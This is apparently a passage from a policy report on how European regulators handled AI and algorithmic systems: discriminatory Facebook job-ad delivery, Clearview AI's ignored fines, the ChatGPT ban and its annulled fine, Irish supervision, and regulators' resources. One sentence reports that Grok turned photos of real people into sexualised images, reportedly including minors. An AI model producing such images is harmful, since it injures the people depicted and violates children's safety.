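European complainants had no equivalent of HUD to investigate for them, so they started with test adverts. Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, advertised real vacancies on Facebook without choosing a sex for the audience. In its British test in 2021, 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics were men and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. According to KVIA, an American broadcaster, the group found similar biases in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa. Two women's rights organisations, Bureau Clara Wichmann in the Netherlands and Fondation des Femmes in France, used the results in four complaints.

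On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in opinion 2025-17 that Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook's adverts in Europe, had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex when showing job adverts to Dutch users (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). In the Institute's view, the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

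Meta lost on the burden of proof because it could not rebut the presumption of discrimination that the test adverts had raised. This was a much better use of the rule than in the case against VU Amsterdam, where the university could answer general research with one student's login records. Meta had the delivery figures for every job advert on Facebook in the Netherlands, so only Meta could have shown that the test adverts were unusual, if they were.

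Meta could also have tried to justify the skew. Its aim of showing people adverts that interest them is legitimate, and advertisers want clicks. But it would have had to show that the skew was necessary, and by then a system it ran in America had been reducing the skew for two years. Meta could reply that the system costs advertisers 12% more, which is a serious concern for a small employer, but Meta could cover the extra cost itself.

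The Institute told Meta to revise its algorithm, but the ruling is not binding. The Institute can't fine Meta for ignoring it or inspect any changes Meta makes. A Dutch court may follow the Institute's reasoning or reach a different conclusion. Bureau Clara Wichmann or a woman who missed a vacancy would have to go to court for an enforceable order. This would be difficult for an individual, because people don't know which adverts Facebook has not shown them. A foundation is better placed because Dutch law lets it bring a collective action and it can buy its own adverts to gather evidence.

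### The French decision

On 10 October 2025 France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also found that Meta's distribution of job adverts was indirect discrimination based on sex. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take measures to ensure that job adverts do not discriminate, and gave them three months to report back, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the decision on 4 November.

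The Défenseur has slightly more leverage than the Dutch Institute because it can follow an ignored recommendation with an injunction and then a public report. That threat works best on an organisation that wants to avoid attention, but the press in several countries had already covered the decision against Meta, so a second report would add little. The Défenseur's right to submit observations in a lawsuit could matter more, because the judge could order Meta to act.

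Both bodies classified the discrimination as indirect, which allows Meta to try to justify it. *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, an article in HRD, a trade publication for personnel managers, reports the Défenseur's finding as being that the system treats users "differently because of their gender", which sounds more like direct discrimination. The correct classification depends on whether the prediction uses the sex that people enter in their profiles or only proxies, such as the pages they have liked.

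The US government alleged in 2022 that Meta fed data on users' sex and race into its delivery system. Meta denied liability and settled, so the government never had to prove this. Test adverts can't resolve the question, because they show who saw an advert but not why the model chose those people. A data protection authority could demand the list of inputs, as the Dutch authority did with the childcare benefit model.

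### What a test advert can prove

The audience for a test advert depends on what other advertisers pay that day. Women may be expensive to reach for reasons unrelated to the job, but that would push every advert towards men. If an advert for a mechanic goes to men while one for a nursery nurse goes to women, during the same hours and at the same budget, price can't explain both results. For this reason, *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) recommends comparing pairs of adverts instead of judging a single advert by whether half its audience is women.

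Meta could also object that a handful of test adverts is weak evidence about the millions it delivers. Ali and colleagues conceded that their results covered only their own adverts. A test of this size gives a poor estimate of the average skew, but it only has to make discrimination plausible to shift the burden of proof, and audits of different adverts, years and countries have mostly produced similar results.

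More men than women apply for mechanics' jobs, so the objection that the algorithm just reflects what people want is a better one, and it might justify some skew. But the bidding can enlarge the difference, as it did for the garage. The Dutch Institute had already told the dating app Breeze that it may not amplify its users' preferences, even though people are entitled to have them. The case is stronger for jobs, because a woman who would like to be a mechanic loses a chance at work if Facebook assumes she wouldn't.

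The method is harder to apply to race, because Facebook tells advertisers the sex of their audience but not its ethnic origin. American researchers got around this with voter records that list people's race, but most European countries keep no such records. This probably explains why the European complaints were about sex. Researchers can guess ethnic origin from surnames, but wrong guesses hide part of the skew.

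Guessing users' race from their surnames can make the skew in an advert's audience look smaller than it is. Suppose an advert reaches 30 of every 100 Black users and 10 of every 100 white users, so Black users make up 75% of an audience drawn from equal groups. A researcher uses surnames to build two lists of 100 people, and a fifth of each list is in the wrong group. The advert reaches 26 people on the "Black" list (24 Black and 2 white) and 14 on the "white" list, so the researcher concludes that 65% of the audience is Black. With a smaller skew or worse guesses, the difference could be too small to distinguish from chance.

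### A correction for European job adverts

In Europe, Meta has so far relied on targeting rules. Austin wrote in a 2023 post that advertisers in certain European countries may not choose the age, sex or postcode of the audience for job adverts, but he announced the delivery correction only for the United States and Canada. The targeting rules don't address the Dutch and French findings, because Global Witness had not targeted its adverts at either sex.

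A European version for sex alone would be easier to build than the American one. Most users already state their sex in their profiles, and the GDPR does not treat it as sensitive data. Estimating users' ethnic origin from surnames would be much harder to defend under the GDPR.

Splitting an advert's budget may be cheaper than adjusting bids. Imana and colleagues ran one copy of an advert for each group and divided the money between the copies. If women cost more to reach, their copy gets more money. This method reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and cost advertisers less.

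Corpus and Koenecke tried a version of this for the state agency on Google in early 2025. Campaigns aimed at men and women would miss users whose sex Google can't identify, and these users may more often be poor or non-binary, so the researchers gave them a share of the budget too. The skew fell, at a lower cost than splitting the budget strictly between men and women. Meta's own correction for sex leaves such users out of its calculation.

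Where Meta bars employers on Facebook from choosing the sex of an advert's audience, they can't split the budget between men and women themselves. The ban stops them from excluding women, but also from correcting the algorithm's bias towards men. Lifting it would let employers exclude women again, so Meta should split the budget itself and give each employer the resulting figures. The Dutch Institute and the Défenseur could check the result without access to Meta's code by buying pairs of job adverts every few months, at about €20 each, and publishing how many men and women saw them.

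## Developers based abroad: Clearview AI and ChatGPT, 2020–2026

Meta manages its European adverts through a company in Dublin, so the Dutch and French equality bodies could address their findings to a business inside the EU. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police forces, has no office there. OpenAI had none either when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Article 3 of the GDPR extends the law to any organisation abroad that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A data protection authority can therefore investigate and fine a developer in New York or San Francisco, but it can't seize money there.

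### How the face database works

The British Upper Tribunal's judgment in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes how Clearview's system works. Programs called crawlers collect pictures of faces and related data from public web pages. Software then converts each face into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists. A client such as a police force uploads a photo of someone it wants to identify. The system looks for the most similar vectors and returns the matching photos with their related data.

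noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, reports that Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photos, about seven for every person alive. At that scale even excellent software makes mistakes. If it wrongly matched two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, each search would still turn up about 60 photos of the wrong people.

Clearview attracted little attention until The New York Times described its business in 2020. According to noyb, the police, Walmart and Bank of America had used the software. SecurityWeek reports that Clearview may no longer sell its main database to private clients in the United States.

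Most people in the database don't know they are in it. An Austrian man found out by asking Clearview for his data, a right the GDPR gives everyone, and complained to the Datenschutzbehörde, the authority that had banned the job centre score. The company's own records made the case easy to prove. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, reported the decision of 10 May 2023 in its notice *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). The Austrian authority found that Clearview had created biometric data by measuring the man's face, which Article 9 of the GDPR forbids without a special justification. Clearview had also used his photos for a completely different purpose from the one they were posted for. The authority ordered the company to erase his data and appoint a representative in the EU, but did not fine it.

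Even this order to erase one man's data is hard to carry out permanently. Clearview can delete every photo that matches his face, but its crawlers will probably find the same photos again. To keep him out of its database, it would have to store the vector for his face and reject each new photo that matches it, which means keeping data it was supposed to erase. An order covering a whole country is even harder to carry out, because a face doesn't show where a person lives. The company would have to guess from web addresses, captions and location tags.

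### Fines that Clearview ignored

Six European authorities have ruled against Clearview:

| Country | Year | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting and delete |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the order | Stop collecting and delete |
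| Austria | 2023 | None | Erase one man's data, appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for disobeying the orders | Four orders that amount to a ban |

Without the possible Dutch penalty, the EU total is €95.7 million, which fits noyb's figure of roughly €100 million. noyb writes that Clearview ignored the EU decisions and did not challenge any of them.

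The French case shows how little a conditional fine can achieve against such a company. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*, the CNIL gave Clearview two months to stop collecting data on people in France, delete what it had and prove it had done so, or face a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Clearview sent no proof, and in April 2023 the CNIL charged it for 52 days. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had paid none of the penalties. Svea Ekonomi had accepted a prohibition backed by a much smaller conditional fine, but it did business in Finland and so had a reason to stay on good terms with the authorities.

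Clearview's head, Hoan Ton-That, said in 2022 that the company had no clients or premises in France and that EU privacy law did not apply to it, according to Fortune (2024). After the Dutch fine, the company told Tech Monitor that the decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable". The claim that it was unlawful is doubtful, since the GDPR expressly covers some companies without premises in the EU. *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* (Privacy Laws & Business) quotes the authority as saying that the company never objected to the decision and so could no longer appeal. But Clearview has been right so far about enforcement. American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, and the European authorities have found no Clearview assets in Europe that they could seize.

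### The British appeals

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested enforcement. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, fined the company and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' images and delete those it held. Under British law an appeal suspends both the fine and the order, so Clearview has paid only legal fees.

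The First-tier Tribunal ruled in Clearview's favour in October 2023. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal found Clearview's work within the territorial reach of data protection law but outside its subject matter, so the ICO had no power to act. The law excludes certain state activities, and Clearview's clients were foreign police and security services.

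On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling. It held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, so a private company can't claim it on the basis of who its clients are. The tribunal read "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting data with a view to later profiling, even if nobody is watching at the time. It also held that a company's processing can be "related to" monitoring that its clients carry out.

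This broad reading makes sense given what a search produces. Suppose the police in another country upload a photo of a teacher from Leeds. The results might include a picture of her at a demonstration in 2016, her school's staff page and a friend's wedding album. The client would then have much the same information as if somebody had followed her for ten years. The narrower reading would let a company build such files on the whole British population as long as it sold them only to foreign governments.

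Clearview won permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes Clearview's three grounds of appeal, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour, denies that its work is related to monitoring by its clients, and argues that services to foreign states are exempt. It needs to win the first point and one of the other two. If the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people, the identity of its clients no longer helps it.

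Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That would be plausible if the company can't pick out British residents and would have to delete far more than their photos to be safe. But the worry is strange for a company that has ignored similar orders from other countries.

No judgment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. If the ICO wins, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which must decide whether the fine and the order were justified. In the more than four years since the ICO issued them, the courts have considered only whether it had the power to do so.

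### Directors and customers

Since Clearview is out of reach, some have tried to pursue the people who run it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could fine the company's managers personally. In his view, directors are liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and choose not to.

noyb went further on 28 October 2025 and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, which Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) also covered. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties of their own, and Austria has done so for some deliberate breaches. noyb points out that prosecutors can use cross-border procedures that data protection authorities lack, and that executives who travel to Europe would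 risk jail.

A criminal complaint is a more serious threat than another unpaid fine, because a criminal record would stay with the manager personally, not with a foreign subsidiary. But a complaint only asks prosecutors to act. They would have to show what a particular person knew and intended, which is harder than showing that a company holds a photo.

Authorities have found it easier to act against Clearview's customers. Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the software, and the Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using it would be illegal. These measures can keep Clearview out of the European market, but the company can still add European faces to its database because it can collect photos from anywhere.

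### The ChatGPT ban

OpenAI had far more to lose than Clearview because it wanted European users. On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

In April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, and OpenAI met enough of them for the service to return on 28 April. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists a privacy notice, a way for people to opt out of having their data used in training, and an age verification system. For age verification, returning users only had to click to confirm that they were old enough, and new users entered a date of birth, so a child could get in by lying about their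 age.

Still, the Garante achieved more in four weeks than six authorities have against Clearview in four years. The opt-out mattered beyond Italy because OpenAI changed a product used worldwide. The authority needed very little evidence, because anyone who opened ChatGPT could see that it gave no proper notice and did not ask for a user's age. The Garante left the harder question of whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training its models on people's data to a full investigation.

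The same method later worked against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer without an EU office. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante's continuing ban has effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market. A ban on a consumer app works because the developer needs app stores, payments and users in the country, which a company that only takes data out does not need.

### The fine and its annulment

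The investigation ended on 2 November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It alleged that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, trained its models on personal data without a legal basis, given people poor information, lacked age verification, and failed to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. OpenAI now had to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

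OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 after considering only the first, which was that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The dates decided the case:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | Data breach |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | Garante's emergency order |
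| January 2024 | Garante opens the formal proceedings that lead to the fine |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's authority recognises OpenAI Ireland as an EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | Garante's fine |

The one-stop shop gives a company a lead authority only if it has an EU establishment, so in early 2023 any national authority could act against OpenAI. The disagreement was about what happens to a case already under way when the company acquires an establishment. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) sets out the arguments, which went roughly as follows:

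1. The Garante split the case. It sent Ireland the documents on breaches that were still going on, and kept those it considered finished before 15 February 2024. For the finished ones, it said, the rules at the time of the breach applied, and at that time there was no lead authority.
2. The court turned to an opinion the EDPB had adopted in 2019. If a company sets up its main establishment in the EU during a case, the opinion requires authorities to transfer pending cases to the new lead authority.
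3. The Garante replied that the opinion was about continuing breaches. The court disagreed because the opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with such breaches, and "mainly" does not mean "only".
4. The court also thought that jurisdiction has to come first. If it depended on whether a breach had ended, a judge would have to examine the breach to find out who was allowed to examine it.
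5. The law had not changed retroactively, in the court's view. A fact had changed, namely that OpenAI now had an Irish establishment, and the existing rules already dealt with that.

The court then checked the exceptions. A local authority can keep a case that affects only people in its own country, or one that the lead authority declines. It can also take urgent measures for up to three months, so the Garante could still issue an emergency ban like the one of 2023. None of these exceptions covered the fine. Other authorities had already passed their ChatGPT files to Ireland, leaving the Garante to act alone.

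The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully or whether €15 million was a reasonable fine. It made each side pay part of the legal costs because the question was new.

### Did anyone inherit the case?

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) find the judgment unpersuasive because the court explained how the Garante lost jurisdiction, but not how Ireland acquired it over conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country. If that power doesn't reach back to ChatGPT's launch, there may be no authority that can punish what happened then.

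They use DeepSeek to show how this could be abused. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company separately. If DeepSeek opened an office in one EU country and had that office recognised a month before the first fine, all the pending cases would collapse, and the new lead authority might have no power over breaches that had already ended in the other countries.

There is a reasonable case for the court's reading. The one-stop shop exists so that a company doesn't face up to 27 authorities over one product, each with its own interpretation. The EDPB opinion came from the authorities themselves, before anyone knew it would help OpenAI. The line between finished and continuing infringements is also less clear than the Garante assumed. The failure to report the data breach was plainly over, since the GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report. But authorities could disagree about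 whether unlawful training ended when the computers stopped or continues for as long as people use the model, and two of them could then both claim the case or both refuse it.

The court's concern about order is the weaker part of its reasoning. Judges often look briefly at the facts to settle who has jurisdiction, and the date on which a company fixed its privacy notice is usually undisputed. The court could also have asked the EU's Court of Justice how far back the lead authority's power reaches, which Christakis and Monga think is still an open question. One adverb in a guidance document was a thin basis for annulling the whole decision, including the part about the 72 hours.

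The judgment gives national authorities a reason to decide quickly. The Garante would have kept the case if it had issued its decision within about eleven months of the breach, but it took almost twenty. The judgment also gives developers a reason to open an EU office as soon as an investigation starts, although doing so exposes them to enforcement. OpenAI now has a company in Dublin that the Irish authority can inspect, fine and take to court, which no authority has been able to do with Clearview.

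In March the Garante was still waiting for the court's full reasoning before deciding whether to appeal. In June, ADVANT Nctm considered the Italian case closed for now and expected Ireland to take up the allegations.

### Replika and the "only" fine

*Establish, Then Escape?* calls the ChatGPT fine the only one ever imposed on the launch of a generative AI, a system that produces text or images. That is correct only if the claim is limited to launches, because in 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It had blocked Replika in Italy in February 2023, two months before it blocked ChatGPT, and found that Luka lacked a valid legal basis, an adequate privacy notice and a working age check.

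Replika had been available since 2017, so the Garante was judging an established app. The Cross-Border Data Forum more carefully describes the ChatGPT decision as the only final one covering November 2022 to March 2023, when ChatGPT first reached the public.

Luka had no EU office, so the reasoning in the OpenAI judgment doesn't affect its fine. The fine may be as hard to collect as Clearview's, but Luka has business to lose in Europe, since it sells Replika subscriptions to the app's users.

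### Supervision in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. Most of its work on AI does not lead to fines. In a process it calls supervision, companies discuss a planned product with the DPC before launch, hand over their risk assessments and receive recommendations. The DPC's report on this work, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes the process as voluntary and compares it to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can develop a product under an authority's guidance.

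Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and DeepSeek, and most of the contacts ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's contacts with companies and that 79% of those AI contacts concern generative AI. About one contact in five is therefore about generative AI.

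Transparency was the most frequent topic, coming up in 72% of the supervision function's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies had reasons for saying little. For example, a bank that explains how its software spots fraud also helps fraudsters avoid detection. But the DPC insisted that companies inform people before using their data, and that a notice published afterwards doesn't make up for failing to do so.

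The report's main text has about one page on automated decisions, the subject of most of the older cases, and about seven on the legal basis for using data. This partly reflects what the companies were building. It also means that 180 reviews have added little to public knowledge of whether the products treat women or ethnic minorities worse.

Meta's training plans are the best example of what supervision can achieve. In June 2024, after pressure from the DPC, Meta paused its plan to train language models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. During the pause the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which gave the national authorities a common position that December. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on what the models could reveal. Users therefore had a chance to object before Meta used their posts,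 which a fine three years later would not have given them.

### Grok

The DPC was less patient with X (formerly Twitter), which used public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop this, using an urgent power for the first time. According to the law firm William Fry, X gave the court undertakings to suspend its use of the data in question and later made them permanent. Such undertakings bind a company more strongly than promises to an authority, because breaking them can be contempt of court.

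But the undertakings covered only specified data and did not settle how X could train Grok in future. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that in January 2026 users found Grok could turn ordinary photos of real people into sexualised images, reportedly including images of minors. The DPC opened a second inquiry in February. It doesn't appear to have decided either inquiry by early December.

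By then the DPC had a third dispute with X, over Grok Bot, an AI agent that gathers information about other people while carrying out tasks for users. X had been using this information for training but paused at the DPC's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites POLITICO. The pause came within weeks of the DPC raising its concerns, whereas the formal inquiry into Grok's training had been running for 19 months.

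Grok Bot was part of a wider problem. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced in its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026) that several global technology companies had planned to train their models on private messages. An AI agent with access to someone's email also reads what their friends, patients or employees wrote, and those people have not agreed to this. The companies gave the DPC "clear commitments" not to train on private messages. Several also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health information, but talks on that continue.

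### The Belgian order

Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données, has issued a formal decision on a similar issue. *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, dated 17 November 2026, announces its ruling on a complaint about an app for building personalised chatbots. The company trained its model on users' conversations.

The authority found that the company could train on ordinary conversations without consent, because it had a legitimate interest in better answers, users could expect the training, and there were safeguards. For sensitive conversations, which revealed someone's health, religion or sexual orientation, the company needed explicit consent, which it did not have. Its privacy information was also inadequate.

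The company got a reprimand and four months to comply. If it misses that deadline, it owes €1,000 a day for each of two breaches, or €730,000 for a full year. That would be trivial for Google but could hurt a small developer. The company can still appeal.

The line between the two kinds of conversation will be difficult to draw in practice. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe that is easy to swallow after radiotherapy has disclosed a serious illness. A filter that looks for medical words will miss many such remarks, so the safest course may be to ask all users for explicit consent. Other developers can still learn from the decision which data they can use and why.

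### Private promises and public findings

The Irish method has clear advantages. The DPC can deal with dozens of products in the time one inquiry takes, and it can prevent harm that no fine would undo. Its fines have also been slow to collect. By September 2026, companies had paid barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

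The main disadvantage is that outsiders can't tell what a company promised or whether it kept its word. The December statement names no company and doesn't reproduce the commitments. A user whose private messages end up in a training set has no document to show a court, and a competitor doesn't know whether the same rule applies to it. The DPC did state one rule for all companies, that training on private communications breaches the GDPR, but it didn't give the reasoning that a formal decision would contain.

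A regulator's inaction can also look like approval. In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused, noting that its view matched that of the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which had taken no action against Meta. The court had done its own analysis, but the consumer organisation could not examine what Meta had told the DPC over the previous year.

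The one-stop shop makes this more important. If Belgium handles a case gently, other authorities can still be strict with other companies, but when the DPC settles a matter privately with a company based in Dublin, it has in practice settled it for most of the EU. Other authorities can object to a draft decision from Ireland and take the dispute to the EDPB, but this procedure does not cover recommendations made during supervision.

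The DPC could publish more of the results of its supervision without slowing it down. It could name the company and publish its commitment once the product is on the market, when there is less reason for commercial secrecy. For the most important commitments, it could ask for undertakings to the High Court, as it did with X.

The DPC could also test the companies' commitments. To check the one on private messages, its staff could open a few hundred email accounts, fill them with invented names and phrases that exist nowhere else, connect the companies' agents and later search the training files for those phrases. A single match would prove that a company had broken its promise. Finding none would be weaker evidence that it had complied, because the company might have reworded the messages or searched them for the planted phrases first.

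## Staff, budgets and the fate of fines, 2018–2026

Testing a company's promise with planted phrases would take several specialists weeks. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 295 employees for all its work at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Maples Group. It received 16,160 new cases from individuals that year, 45% more than in 2024 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It closed 11,734, about 4,400 fewer than it received (McCann FitzGerald, *DPC Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

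### Money and people

To support its request to the Irish government for an extra €10 million, the DPC compared itself with the European Commission. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reports that the European Commission had 270 people and €55 million just for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, while the DPC had 280 people and €29.4 million for all its work. The two budgets may not cover the same costs, and the EDPB (2022) warns that national authorities' budgets are hard to compare because their tasks differ. But the DPC supervises Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft for most of the EU, and it has less money than the Dutch authority, which had almost €37 million in 2023.

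France's CNIL had a flat budget in 2024 and 2025. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, told members of parliament in December 2025 that it had received nearly 18,000 complaints in 2024 and 28% more, or about 23,000, in 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 24*, 2025). Before the GDPR, it received about 7,000 a year.

The equality bodies have a harder time. France's Défenseur des droits had 262 posts and a budget of €30.9 million in 2025, and received 165,011 complaints and requests for information, or about 630 per post. Discrimination is only one of its five fields, and 41% of its complaints concern the rights of foreigners, mostly the renewal of residence permits. It relies on 650 volunteers, and it had to save about €500,000 in 2025. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, which brought the case against Svea, is a far smaller body. An Equinet profile appears to put its yearly budget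 at about €1.7 million before 2020.

These totals do not distinguish staff who could analyse a scoring model from lawyers and case handlers. The best evidence on that comes from *GDPR in practice* (2024), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) based on 70 interviews with staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. Interviewees in almost ten countries complained of too few IT experts, and one authority had only two. At least eight authorities trained IT specialists who then left for better pay in the private sector.

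If each of those two works 200 days a year and a proper examination of one model takes 40 days, together they could examine ten models a year with no other duties. But they would also have to deal with data breaches. Organisations across Europe now report 443 breaches a day, 22% more than a year earlier, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026).

The CNIL is better placed, with an AI department and, since 2023, a team of three economists who study how companies make money from personal data. Authorities can also ask for help from the EDPB's pool of outside experts, and the Défenseur leads an Equinet working group on AI. Sharing specialists makes sense because a dozen countries often face the same company's product.

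Lack of money also limits where and how authorities can inspect. In two countries, high travel costs confined investigations to the capital, and some authorities could not buy portable equipment for securing evidence on site. These authorities would struggle to carry out an inspection like the Garante's of Foodinho.

The rise in complaints also leaves authorities less time for investigations they start themselves. The GDPR obliges an authority to deal with every complaint, however trivial, so most authorities do that first and open their own investigations with whatever time remains. Yet the Dutch investigation of childcare benefit, the Austrian investigation of the job centre score and the first Italian inspection of Foodinho did not depend on a complaint from someone the system had harmed. An authority that spends its year on complaints about unanswered emails and neighbours' cameras will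 find fewer such systems.

Twenty of the authorities called their funding insufficient in 2023, which is unsurprising because public bodies nearly always want more money. The interviews are more convincing because, in two authorities, legal officers told FRA that they could not open certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers thought the resources were sufficient. If the authorities had been using the interviews to lobby, the managers would have been the first to complain.

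### How few cases end in a fine

Critics of the GDPR most often quote the figure that 1.3% of cases end in a fine. It comes from noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025), an analysis of EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023. noyb counted both complaints and the authorities' own investigations as cases. The rate ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, with Ireland at 0.26% and France at 0.10%.

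The sanction rate depends heavily on whether one counts inspections or complaints. In 2024 and 2025 the CNIL carried out 628 inspections, which led to 305 formal notices to comply and 148 sanctions, or about one sanction for every four inspections. Over the same two years it received about 41,000 complaints, or about 280 for every sanction. A company that the CNIL inspects runs a serious risk of being sanctioned, but few companies are ever inspected. Many complaints also end without a fine for good reasons, for example because the company finally sends the person their data.

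noyb contrasts Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022, from 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued there that year. This is a poor comparison, since a roadside camera detects the offence and proves it in one photograph. noyb has a better point about simple breaches, such as ignoring a request for personal data, which an authority could fine almost as routinely. France introduced a simplified procedure after a reform in 2022, and the CNIL has used it for 119 sanctions. That helps with ignored letters, but nobody can examine a scoring model that way.

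### Announced, contested, collected

DLA Piper counts €7.1 billion in GDPR fines between May 2018 and January 2026 across the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The total leaves out fines that some authorities keep confidential, and it may include French fines under separate cookie rules. Denis gave a lower figure of €5.6 billion over seven years for the GDPR alone. By DLA Piper's count, Ireland accounts for €4.04 billion, or 57%, and nine of the ten largest fines went to big technology companies.

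Courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about €2.8 billion in fines, nearly 40% of the total, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), which credits the figure to data compiled by Alliance Risk. Two fines make up about 70% of that amount. A court has annulled the €746 million fine against Amazon, and the €1.2 billion fine against Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States is under appeal in Ireland. Meta may still lose, so PPC Land's heading for this passage goes too far in treating all of the 40% as money that never existed.

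PPC Land also quotes noyb's figure that authorities had collected only 0.6% of fines, but that figure covers only Irish fines. In newer Irish figures, barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion had been paid, or 0.4%. Part of the reason, The Irish Times explains, is that a DPC fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. The low percentage therefore mostly reflects how long the court cases take, and doesn't predict who will win them.

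Google's latest fine shows how long that can be. Complaints about its use of people's location data go back to 2018, and the DPC opened its inquiry in 2020. The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026) reports that the DPC fined Google €403 million on 21 September 2026 because three features had processed location data unlawfully and unfairly. Users may not have known that the data was used to influence them with adverts. By November, Google had challenged the fine in court (The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026)).

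A company gains by delaying payment of a fine, unless a court later adds interest. At an interest rate of 3%, keeping €403 million for another year earns about €12 million, which can cover substantial legal costs. Smaller companies have more reason to settle, as Foodinho did when it took the Italian discount for paying early.

Still, announced fines have some effect before anyone pays them. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% thought a fine on their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% thought fines on other organisations also did so. Fines that stay unpaid for five years presumably persuade fewer decision-makers.

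### Amazon's €746 million

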